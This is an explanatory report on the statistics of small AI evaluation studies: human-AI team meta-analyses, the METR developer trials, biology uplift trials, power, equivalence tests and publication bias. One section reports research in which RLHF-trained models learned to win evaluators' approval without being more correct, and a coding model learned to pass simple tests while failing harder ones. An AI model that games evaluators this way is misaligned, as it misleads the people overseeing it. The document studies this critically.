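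Results varied so much between experiments that neither average describes a typical case. The researchers attribute about 98% of the variation in the second comparison to differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were the better of the two, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to ignore bad advice.

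Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for publication bias by checking whether smaller experiments reported larger effects, as they would if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They found no sign of this in the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone (p = 0.44), but clear signs in the comparison with people alone (p = 0.002). The gain of 0.64 over people alone is therefore probably too high. Most researchers want to show that AI helps people, so disappointing results are easiest to leave unpublished in that comparison.

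Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. They excluded papers that recorded only how people felt about a system. The pattern was similar, with people and AI together showing a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone. Smaller experiments again reported larger gains over people alone. Only 171 of the results, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether adding a person was worthwhile.

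Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). That comparison was exploratory and not corrected for the many features tested. It was also made between different experiments, so something else about those experiments may be responsible.

An explanation can raise people's average accuracy merely by being persuasive. Suppose it makes them ten percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. On a question with two possible answers, their accuracy then changes by 10 × (2p − 1) points, where p is the fraction of the time the AI is right. They gain two points if the AI is right 60% of the time and nine if it is right 95% of the time, but in both cases they catch fewer of its mistakes. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong outcome to measure for people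 whose job is to oversee the AI, and researchers should report separately how people do when the AI is wrong.

### When approval is the target

Training can widen the gap between what people approve and what is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this with two language models that were small even for their time. One answered questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The study compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether the answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

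After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, while the share that was correct barely changed. On questions about stories that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41% of the earlier answers and 65% of the later ones. With a second reward model, acceptance rose from 47% to 70%, and for programs it rose from 30% to 48%. A developer who used approval to track progress would have concluded each time that the model had improved.

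Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate before and after to check whether a few easily misled participants could explain the results. The increase was significant for both versions of the story task (p = 0.003 for each) but only barely significant for the programming task (p = 0.049), although nine of the ten students got worse. If the average student's error rate rose by 14 percentage points, as the overall rate did, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about zero to 29 points (calculated from the published figures). Ten students are enough to suggest the direction of the effect but too few to estimate its size precisely.

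The time limit matters more than the number of people. Three minutes is far too short to read a QuALITY story. Even before RLHF, people misjudged more than 40% of the answers, close to the 50% error rate expected from guessing. The experiment shows what can happen when hurried people judge answers, and careful readers might have been misled less often. But hurried judgment is realistic, since people who rate chatbots often spend only about a minute on it.

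The researchers trained the program-writing model without human ratings. They rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct, the models improved and misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

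### Noisy measures

A measure can also track the right thing unreliably. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than noise. A person who takes two versions of a short test on the same day will usually get two different scores.

Suppose a training course raises people's skill by 5 points, and skill varies between people with a standard deviation of 10. The true standardised effect is 5/10 = 0.5. If the test has a reliability of 0.5, half of the variance in its scores is noise, so the variance is 200 instead of 100 and the standard deviation is about 14.1. The average gain is still 5 points, but the standardised effect is now

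0.5 × √0.5 ≈ 0.35.

The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if the effect is about 30% smaller, the number needed for 80% power doubles, from about 63 per group to about 125.

Statistically significant results from small studies usually overstate the effect, which can more than cancel this shrinkage. With 20 people per group, the significant estimates would average about 0.8, well above the true effect of 0.5.

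Measuring each person more than once can solve much of this problem. The average of k equally good tests has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one test. Averaging four tests that each have a reliability of 0.5 raises it to 0.8, and the study then needs only 25% more people than it would with a perfect measure. Averaging several evaluators' judgments of the same AI output can improve reliability in the same way. In Wen's experiment, two people's judgments of the same program correlated at 0.63, which is a rough estimate of the reliability of one person's verdict. Averaging two verdicts would raise it to about 0.77.

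Averaging responses removes only random noise. Even if Buçinca's participants had given the same preference every time the researchers asked, they would still have preferred the explanation that worked less well.

### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, combined small groups, many measurements and doubtful outcomes. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions while wearing electrodes that recorded their brain activity. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without help and people from the group without tools used ChatGPT.

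The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are related. Its members felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users still showed signs of "under-engagement". Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that over four months, ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", and called the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

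MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage* lists reports on the study "Your Brain on ChatGPT" by CNN, *Nature*, *The New Yorker* and others. Kosmyna told *Scientific American* that the study could not show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists not to use the words "dumb", "brain rot" or "harm". The request was fair, but "cognitive debt" in the paper's own title also suggests lasting damage.

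With 18 people per group, a comparison between two groups has 80% power only if the true difference is nearly one standard deviation. With nine per group, the average in the fourth and final session, the difference has to be about 1.4 standard deviations. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that a study of this design would need about 159 people for 95% power to detect a medium-sized effect. They also could not tell how *Your Brain on ChatGPT* had corrected for multiple comparisons across as many as 1,000 tests of brain connections. The paper's results and discussion sections give opposite directions for one result from the fourth session.

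Even with more participants and a clear correction, it would still be uncertain what the measurements mean. Pasting in ChatGPT's sentences is a different task from composing every line, so different brain activity is not surprising, and weaker connectivity need not mean less thinking. People are also likely to have trouble quoting sentences they didn't write. Stanković and colleagues argue that understanding would be a better sign of learning than quoting, and point out that the researchers asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers.

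The search-engine group and the group without tools did not differ significantly in quoting, but with 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers therefore go too far when they treat this result as evidence that searching did no harm.

The claim about lasting effects has the weakest support. Everyone in the fourth session changed tools and wrote on a topic they had seen before, so the effects of switching tools, practice and earlier ChatGPT use are hard to separate. A better test would include people who kept the same tool and also wrote on a familiar topic.

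Kosmyna and Hauptmann wrote in 2025 that peer review had begun and might take up to two years. The Media Lab later told Refractor that it does not give interviews about research still awaiting review. In September 2026, *PAUSE*, a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, still cited the study as a preprint and repeated its finding of "lingering effects". That finding comes from the former ChatGPT users among those last 18 people.

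## What do trials of people with and without AI show when the result is null or changes?

In the first half of 2025, METR ran an uplift trial with 16 experienced software developers. Each developer listed real tasks from an open-source project they knew well and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

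Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. On average, the 34 economists who made forecasts expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and the 54 machine-learning researchers expected a cut of 38%.

The gap between belief and measurement is the most secure of these findings, because a 20% saving is far outside the interval. The size of the slowdown is less certain and depends partly on a statistical adjustment. Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but judging by the developers' own predictions, these tasks happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%.

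Sixteen people were too few to show which developers AI helps. The one participant with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them used, worked faster with AI, which suggested that the others might only need practice. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that their own experience had been misreported and was also above 50 hours. This developer had been slower with AI, and including them would have changed the group's estimated time saving from about 25% to roughly zero.

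### A second trial with a different result

METR started another trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Neither result is statistically significant, and METR calls the data an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrected people who had posted that METR found an 18% productivity boost.

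The results could have changed by chance, because AI tools improved, or because different developers and tasks entered the trial.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the change. The returning developers' result differs from the first trial's by about 2.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.02 (calculated from the published intervals, treating the trials as independent). An estimate that doesn't differ significantly from zero can still differ significantly from an earlier estimate. But this calculation compares ten developers with the original sixteen, so part of the change may come from who returned. A better test would use METR's published data from both trials to compare the ten with their own earlier results.

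METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but it does not trust the trial's estimate of how much, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand. The cut in pay probably made this worse.

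Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them. The average time with AI is then 1.6 hours, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the average for the remaining seven is about 1.86 hours, and the measured saving is only 7%. The coin toss still gives a fair comparison for the seven tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

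Dropping tasks after random assignment causes a different problem, because it makes the comparison unfair. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly abandon the long tasks, work without AI looks faster than it is.

These kinds of selection make AI look less useful than it is, so they don't explain well why the result moved from a slowdown towards a saving, though they may well explain why the saving was so small. Becker and colleagues had already raised the possibility of such selection in the first trial. After that trial, one developer said they would probably not take part again because they didn't want to give up AI on half their tasks.

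A larger sample does not remove this bias. The second trial had more than three times as many developers and tasks as the first, yet METR considers it only very weak evidence about how much the effect has changed.

Researchers can roughly estimate how much selection might matter, although they cannot recover the times for tasks that nobody submitted. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 6% time saving across the whole sample, with 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% for the rest. The overall estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of all developers and tasks were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect and does not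 present the 20% as a best guess.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they now run several AI agents at once and work on something else while they wait. METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments and having the researchers choose the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial could no longer compare the same person's work with and without AI.

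Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they rely on people's beliefs about how much AI helps them, which can be wrong. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The earlier date falls within the first trial, when AI was slowing developers down. The survey asked different people, and about value rather than speed, which could explain the difference, but METR also has doubts about the size of the estimates. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it examined, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

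### Nine successes among 153 people

Selection was far less of a problem in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, because participants assigned to work without AI gave it up for only a few hours a day in a laboratory, not in their own jobs. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Their pre-registered main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks within eight weeks, and the people who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

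Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The p-value was 0.759, which is so high because the test was only for a benefit from AI, and the AI group did slightly worse.

The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 0.038,

so the 95% interval runs from about −9 to +6 points (calculated from the published counts). With so few successes this is approximate, but more exact methods move each end by only about a point.

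Hong and colleagues had planned for much easier tasks. They expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. In the trial, only 6.6% of people without AI succeeded. At that rate, an ordinary two-sided test would have had 80% power only if AI had raised the success rate to about 22%. The researchers calculated that their one-sided test had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

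Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8% compared with 6.6% for the group without AI.

### Why readers drew opposite conclusions

How informative a null result is can depend on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters what the trial would find. Their median forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. That 15-point gain is well outside the trial's interval of −9 to +6 points, so the result seems to contradict their forecast. But the same forecast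 is a 2.25-fold increase, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore informative about how many more novices would succeed with AI, but much less so about whether AI could double a novice's chances. This is because so few people succeeded without AI that doubling their number would add less than seven points.

Other results looked better for AI. In one of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025). The second difference is statistically significant, but it comes from one of several comparisons the researchers made, and the people who stay in a trial may differ between the groups in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent.

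The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent comparisons, because someone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also passed the first five, and the same people worked on all the tasks. A few capable participants could therefore put their group ahead at many steps.

Hong and colleagues combined this evidence in a Bayesian model, which starts with assumptions about plausible effects and updates them using the data. They allowed the effect of AI to differ between tasks but assumed that the effects were related, so a benefit in one task counted as some evidence of a benefit in the others. They also accounted for differences in skill between people. For the three core tasks together, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from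 0.69 to 2.35. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range and a 78% probability that AI helped at all.

The raw counts give a ratio of 0.79, so the model changed the direction of the estimate. The model's estimate is reasonable if success at the whole sequence depends on the same skills as the separate tasks, because the model uses much more of the data than the nine successes, which contain little information. It is less convincing if AI helps people get started but not finish. The researchers also designed this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Separate models of how far people progressed gave probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI had helped, depending on the task.

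The paper reports no substantial increase in completion, the main outcome the researchers chose in advance, but its later analyses show signs of a "modest performance benefit". A reader could therefore reasonably conclude that AI did not help or, if they accept the later analyses, that it probably helped a little.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that he considers the result very informative because it surprised most experts and showed how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about. He also thinks such trials may underestimate what AI can do for a determined person, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But people in the AI group who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so it is unclear whether more practice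 would have helped.

After the result was known, Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change seems appropriate, because the trial made large effects in its own setting less likely but did not rule out small ones.

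### Other biology trials

Researchers had already reported null results from smaller trials. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams of three wrote plans that experts scored. The study gave each of two chatbots to only four teams. The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared written answers from people with and without GPT-4. Its 50 experts and 50 students were split into four groups of 25.

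More recent trials have found clearer benefits on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answered difficult questions or wrote code. Anthropic publishes uplift trials in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, 33 biologists with doctoral-level training worked on written plans, and those with the model scored significantly higher than those without it.

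| Trial | People | Result without AI → with AI | Interval or test | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 15 teams of three | Average change of −0.22 on a nine-point scale | p = 0.64; very roughly −1.1 to +0.7 | No measurable change in risk |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Experts +0.88, students +0.25 on a ten-point scale | Not significant after correction | At most a mild uplift |
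| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | 10 for written tasks, 47 for coding | About 5% → 17% correct | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Substantial uplift |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | 6.6% → 5.2% completed | −9 to +6 points | No substantial rise in completion, but a modest benefit |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 | Average score 0.37 → 0.64 | Significant | Uplift, but no fully workable plan |

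The scores in the RAND row come from a summary of the study by AI CERTs, a training company. The interval is a rough calculation from the average change and the p-value, and it is probably too narrow because there were so few teams.

These trials disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. A chatbot can give a user the answer to a written question, but the user still has to do the work in a laboratory. The benefit also varied between written tasks. When novices in the 2026 study were given the key scientific paper for one task, they scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. The study's abstract describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 17% with AI and 5% without it, roughly a 3.4-fold difference.

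Retellings of the RAND result made it sound stronger. RAND's published abstract says that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, which is compatible with a change too small for the study to measure. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk", which a comparison between so few teams cannot support.

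Walsh also describes an extra team that joined partway through the RAND study and had more experience with language models. It scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. The researchers concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. When teams differ that much, a study with a few teams per condition can detect only a very large effect of the chatbot.

Where most researchers would recruit more people, OpenAI deliberately kept the number low because every participant learns something potentially dangerous. The scoring made small effects even harder to find. Walsh notes that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, even if they got those right.

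### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI measured five outcomes, such as accuracy and time, on each of five tasks, separately for experts and students. If it counted all 50 combinations as tests, the Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at that threshold has at least 80% power only for effects of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, compared with 0.7 without the correction.

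None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was a mistake and hid a real risk. He wrote that correcting for many tests makes sense when researchers search through many possible effects without a clear hypothesis, but that the main question in this study was obviously whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate.

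Marcus is largely right about the correction. A strict threshold is suitable for deciding which of 50 differences are real, but not whether GPT-4 helps overall, because a small improvement on every task could miss the threshold in all 50 comparisons and still be clear in the total. OpenAI warned that such corrections are meant to prevent false positives, not false negatives.

His other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compares to five coin tosses all landing heads, a one-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the more knowledgeable ones were in the GPT-4 group, all five results would tend to favor that group. He also cites one task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five high scores would still fall in the GPT-4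 group about 17% of the time (calculated from the counts he gives).

Choosing total accuracy after seeing the results would also be analytic flexibility, since OpenAI had four other measures available. The dispute probably wouldn't have arisen if OpenAI had named one main outcome in advance and treated the rest as exploratory. Marcus also called for a larger follow-up with a single pre-registered test.

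### Showing that an effect is small

To show that an effect is small, researchers can use an equivalence test. They start by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter and check whether the data rule this out, whereas in an ordinary test they start by assuming that there is no effect.

The researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject an increase as large as the margin and the other to reject an equally large decrease. If both tests are significant at the 0.05 level, the effect is probably smaller than the margin in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin in both directions.

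A trial of whether AI helps people do something dangerous only has to rule out an increase in their performance, not a decrease. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. For Hong's main outcome, the upper end of the 90% interval is about five percentage points, so the trial can rule out a rise of six points but not one of four.

| Rise that would matter | Does the trial rule it out? |
|---|---|
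| 15 points, as forecasters expected | Yes |
| 6 points | Yes, narrowly |
| 4 points | No |
| A doubling of the success rate | No |

These conclusions are weaker than those of a planned test, because Hong and colleagues did not choose a margin in advance, and anyone choosing one now already knows which margins the trial would pass. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded in both groups, a trial would need about 850 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of three percentage points.

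The margin can't be calculated from statistics alone, because it depends on how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and OpenAI wrote that nobody knew this. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast of outbreak risk then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If those judgments are sound, a 20-point gain would roughly double the risk, and a company might reasonably choose a margin well below 20 points.

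### Which mistake costs more?

The usual threshold of 0.05 limits false alarms to 5% but doesn't limit missed effects. In Hong's trial, the chance of missing a doubling of the odds was 64%. This balance suits a journal that wants to avoid publishing false discoveries. A company deciding whether a model needs safeguards may need a stricter limit on missed effects than on false alarms, because a missed danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution.

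Let p be the probability that a model gives dangerous help, M the cost of missing this, and F the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. If the safeguards work, adding them is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever p, the probability of danger, is above 1/21, or about 5%, even if the evidence of danger is not statistically significant.

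A null result from a weak trial may not bring p below that 5% threshold. Suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that AI doubles the odds of success and an 80% chance that it does nothing. A trial like Hong's would give a non-significant result 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds and 95% of the time if it does nothing. If the company hears only that the result was not significant, it should lower its estimate from 20% to about 14%. The actual counts, in which the AI group did slightly worse, lower it to about 9%, which is still above the threshold. The starting probability and the costs are invented for illustration, but with any starting probability, the counts are more useful than knowing only that the result was non-significant.

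A company could also choose a looser threshold for raising an alarm. With a one-sided threshold of 0.20, a trial the size of Hong's would miss a doubling of the odds about a third of the time instead of about two thirds, but it would raise four times as many false alarms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. That may be right for announcing a scientific discovery, but it would be a poor trigger for safeguards because a trial of this size would miss a doubling more than 90% of the time.

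False alarms can lead to unnecessary safeguards, which Righetti notes sometimes make models refuse legitimate scientific questions. A company that acts on every small positive result will often be acting on noise. Anthropic nevertheless gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards in 2025, partly because of this kind of evidence from an uplift trial.

How much harm a missed effect can do also depends on whether the company can reverse its decision to release the model. If a later trial finds that the model helps more than people thought, a company that runs it on its own computers can tighten the safeguards. It can't do this for copies that other people have already downloaded, so it may need a stronger null result before it makes a model available for download.

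## How do publication incentives decide which small results are seen?

Readers see only some of the results that small studies produce. Researchers choose how to analyse their data and whether to write up the results, and then journalists and other readers choose which findings to repeat. If people prefer clear or surprising results at any of these points, the visible evidence will look stronger than the full evidence, even when everyone is honest.

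### Choices during the analysis

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reported a real experiment that seemed to show an impossible result, that listening to a song made people younger. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. Those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth (p = 0.040).

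The researchers then published what they had left out. The study had included 34 students and a third song. The students had answered ten other questions, ranging from their politics to the square root of 100. The team had tested for significance after about every ten participants, with no plan for when to stop. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

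These are all examples of analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose exclusions, measures, tests or stopping points after seeing the data. To measure its effect, Simmons and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment had no effect, starting with 20 people per group.

| What the researchers allow themselves to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond one planned test | 5% |
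| Test two related measures and their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Together, the four freedoms produce far more false positives than the roughly 36% expected if they acted independently, because the choices can be combined. Three measures, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four ways of comparing the conditions make 72 possible analyses (calculated from the paper's description).

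Repeated testing is especially risky in very small studies, where a few new participants can change the result a lot. A team that starts with ten people per group, and tests again each time it adds one person to each group, has a 22% chance of finding a false positive by the time it reaches 50 per group. Starting with 20 per group lowers that chance to 16%.

As a remedy, the researchers wanted authors to disclose their stopping rule, every measure and condition, and the results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. They also asked for a bare minimum of 20 observations per group. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a paper that cited their work to defend a small sample, saying that an "unnecessarily large sample" could have led to a false positive. This gets their argument backwards, because a larger sample does not raise the false positive rate of a planned test.

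### One test can be enough

Running only one test may not avoid this problem, though many researchers reasonably give that reply when they hear about it. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes "fishing", where researchers run many tests and report the best one, from a more innocent practice, where they run a single sensible test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.

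Suppose a team tests whether a tool helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, and half the participants are experts. If everyone seems to improve, the team tests the overall effect. If only the novices seem to improve, it tests the novices, since experts presumably didn't need the help. If only the experts seem to improve, it tests the experts, since novices presumably couldn't use the tool. In each case, the team runs one test and has a plausible reason for choosing it. But if the tool does nothing and the team always picks whichever of the three tests is significant, it will report a false positive about 11.5% of the time.

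Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticise researchers for what they would have done with other data. They answer that a p-value already depends on other data that chance might have produced, so it is correct only if the researchers would have run the same test whatever they had found. They also regret the spread of terms such as "p-hacking", because these suggest deliberate cheating, and researchers who know they didn't cheat may then assume the problem doesn't affect them.

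Because Hong and colleagues had pre-registered the main outcome of their laboratory trial, their headline was a null result on that outcome. Otherwise, they could easily have made the headline the significant benefit in growing cells among people who attended nearly every session.

### Decisions about what to write up

A study may also never be published. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites findings that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results.

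This selection worsens the effects of flexible analysis. Suppose 100 teams each test a method that makes no difference and publish at the same rates as those antidepressant trials. The table combines those rates with the simulated false positives.

| How the teams analyse their data | Teams with a significant result | Published studies that report an effect |
|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 5 | 10% |
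| Extra measures and extra participants | 14 | 26% |
| The same, plus gender | 31 | 48% |
| All four freedoms | 61 | 76% |

These figures are calculated from the published percentages, and alignment researchers may publish negative results more or less often than drug companies do. But the figures show that moderate selection at two points can make a useless method look well supported, or at least controversial.

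Registered Reports are meant to remove this selection. Researchers submit their hypotheses and methods to a journal, which decides whether to publish before they collect data. If the researchers follow the plan, the journal must publish the paper whatever the result. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals now offer it.

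Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

The researchers think less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible part of the explanation, but the two kinds of paper may also test different kinds of hypotheses. *Registered Reports* describes an early collection of such papers, all of them replications. People often replicate a finding because they doubt it, so those hypotheses may be false more often than usual. Researchers might also save the format for risky ideas because it guarantees publication, or the people who choose it might be more careful than most.

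These explanations could account for a figure as low as 44%, but not one as high as 96%. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with ordinary power would produce fewer positive results than that. The same is true of the claims that the SCORE researchers collected. The likely reasons are selective publication and hypotheses that could succeed in several ways, which is another form of analytic flexibility.

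*Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy* (Bird, 2021) argues that failed replications are consistent with good science if most of the hypotheses that scientists test are false. This is a good explanation of why published findings fail to replicate, but it makes the 96% harder to explain. If one hypothesis in ten is true and power is 80%, only 12.5% of planned tests will be significant. Nearly all the others would have to go unpublished or become positive during the analysis.

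Ordinary pre-registration seems to have a weaker effect than Registered Reports. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers from 2024. Among papers with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of the pre-registered ones and 57% of the rest. But of the 134 pre-registered papers with a hypothesis, 93 had registered either no hypothesis or a different one. In a Registered Report, an editor has to approve any change to the plan. Readers of an ordinary pre-registered study have to compare the plan with the paper themselves.

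### What readers and the press repeat

People who retell a result tend to leave out its uncertainty. For example, the posts that Bowley corrected presented an unreliable estimate from METR's second developer trial as a finding that AI boosts productivity by 18%.

Corrections may also travel less far than the original result. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls that METR's first result was "all over the place", but the blogger came across the February update only later. One blogger's experience is weak evidence about news coverage in general, though a slowdown that almost nobody expected would probably attract more attention than an explanation of why a second experiment had gone wrong.

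A preference for surprising results is especially harmful when studies are small. If people had good reason to expect a different result, the surprising one is unlikely to be true to begin with, and a significant finding from a small study makes it only modestly more likely. The small studies that readers are most likely to hear about may therefore be the ones they should trust least, unless the results were surprising only because expectations were poor. This may apply to the study of developers, since neither the economists nor the machine-learning researchers had much direct evidence for their forecasts.

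### Incentives in alignment research

Alignment researchers often publish on preprint servers, company websites and blogs. This removes one cause of publication bias, because no editor can reject a null result as uninteresting. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) largely describes an experiment that did not work, and many journals would probably have rejected it. But a team that publishes its own work also doesn't have to satisfy a reviewer who asks to see the results with the excluded participants included.

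Researchers also tend to get more credit for showing something first than for checking it. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) criticises machine learning's focus on "wins" and suggests that conferences set aside a track for replications. In the debate research, each new team changed the debaters, the questions or the format. When different designs favour debate, the result is less likely to depend on the details of one experiment. But Simmons and colleagues warn that such "conceptual replications" let researchers make new choices each time, so they are a poor check on analytic flexibility. This risk is smaller for the debate experiments than for most, because they all used judges' accuracy as a main outcome.

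Psychologists generally want to find an effect, but companies often test the safety of their own products and can have a commercial reason to hope for no effect. If a company tests whether its model helps people make weapons, a positive result may mean delays and expensive safeguards. A small trial will probably miss a moderate effect, so it favours the company even if no one hides or distorts anything.

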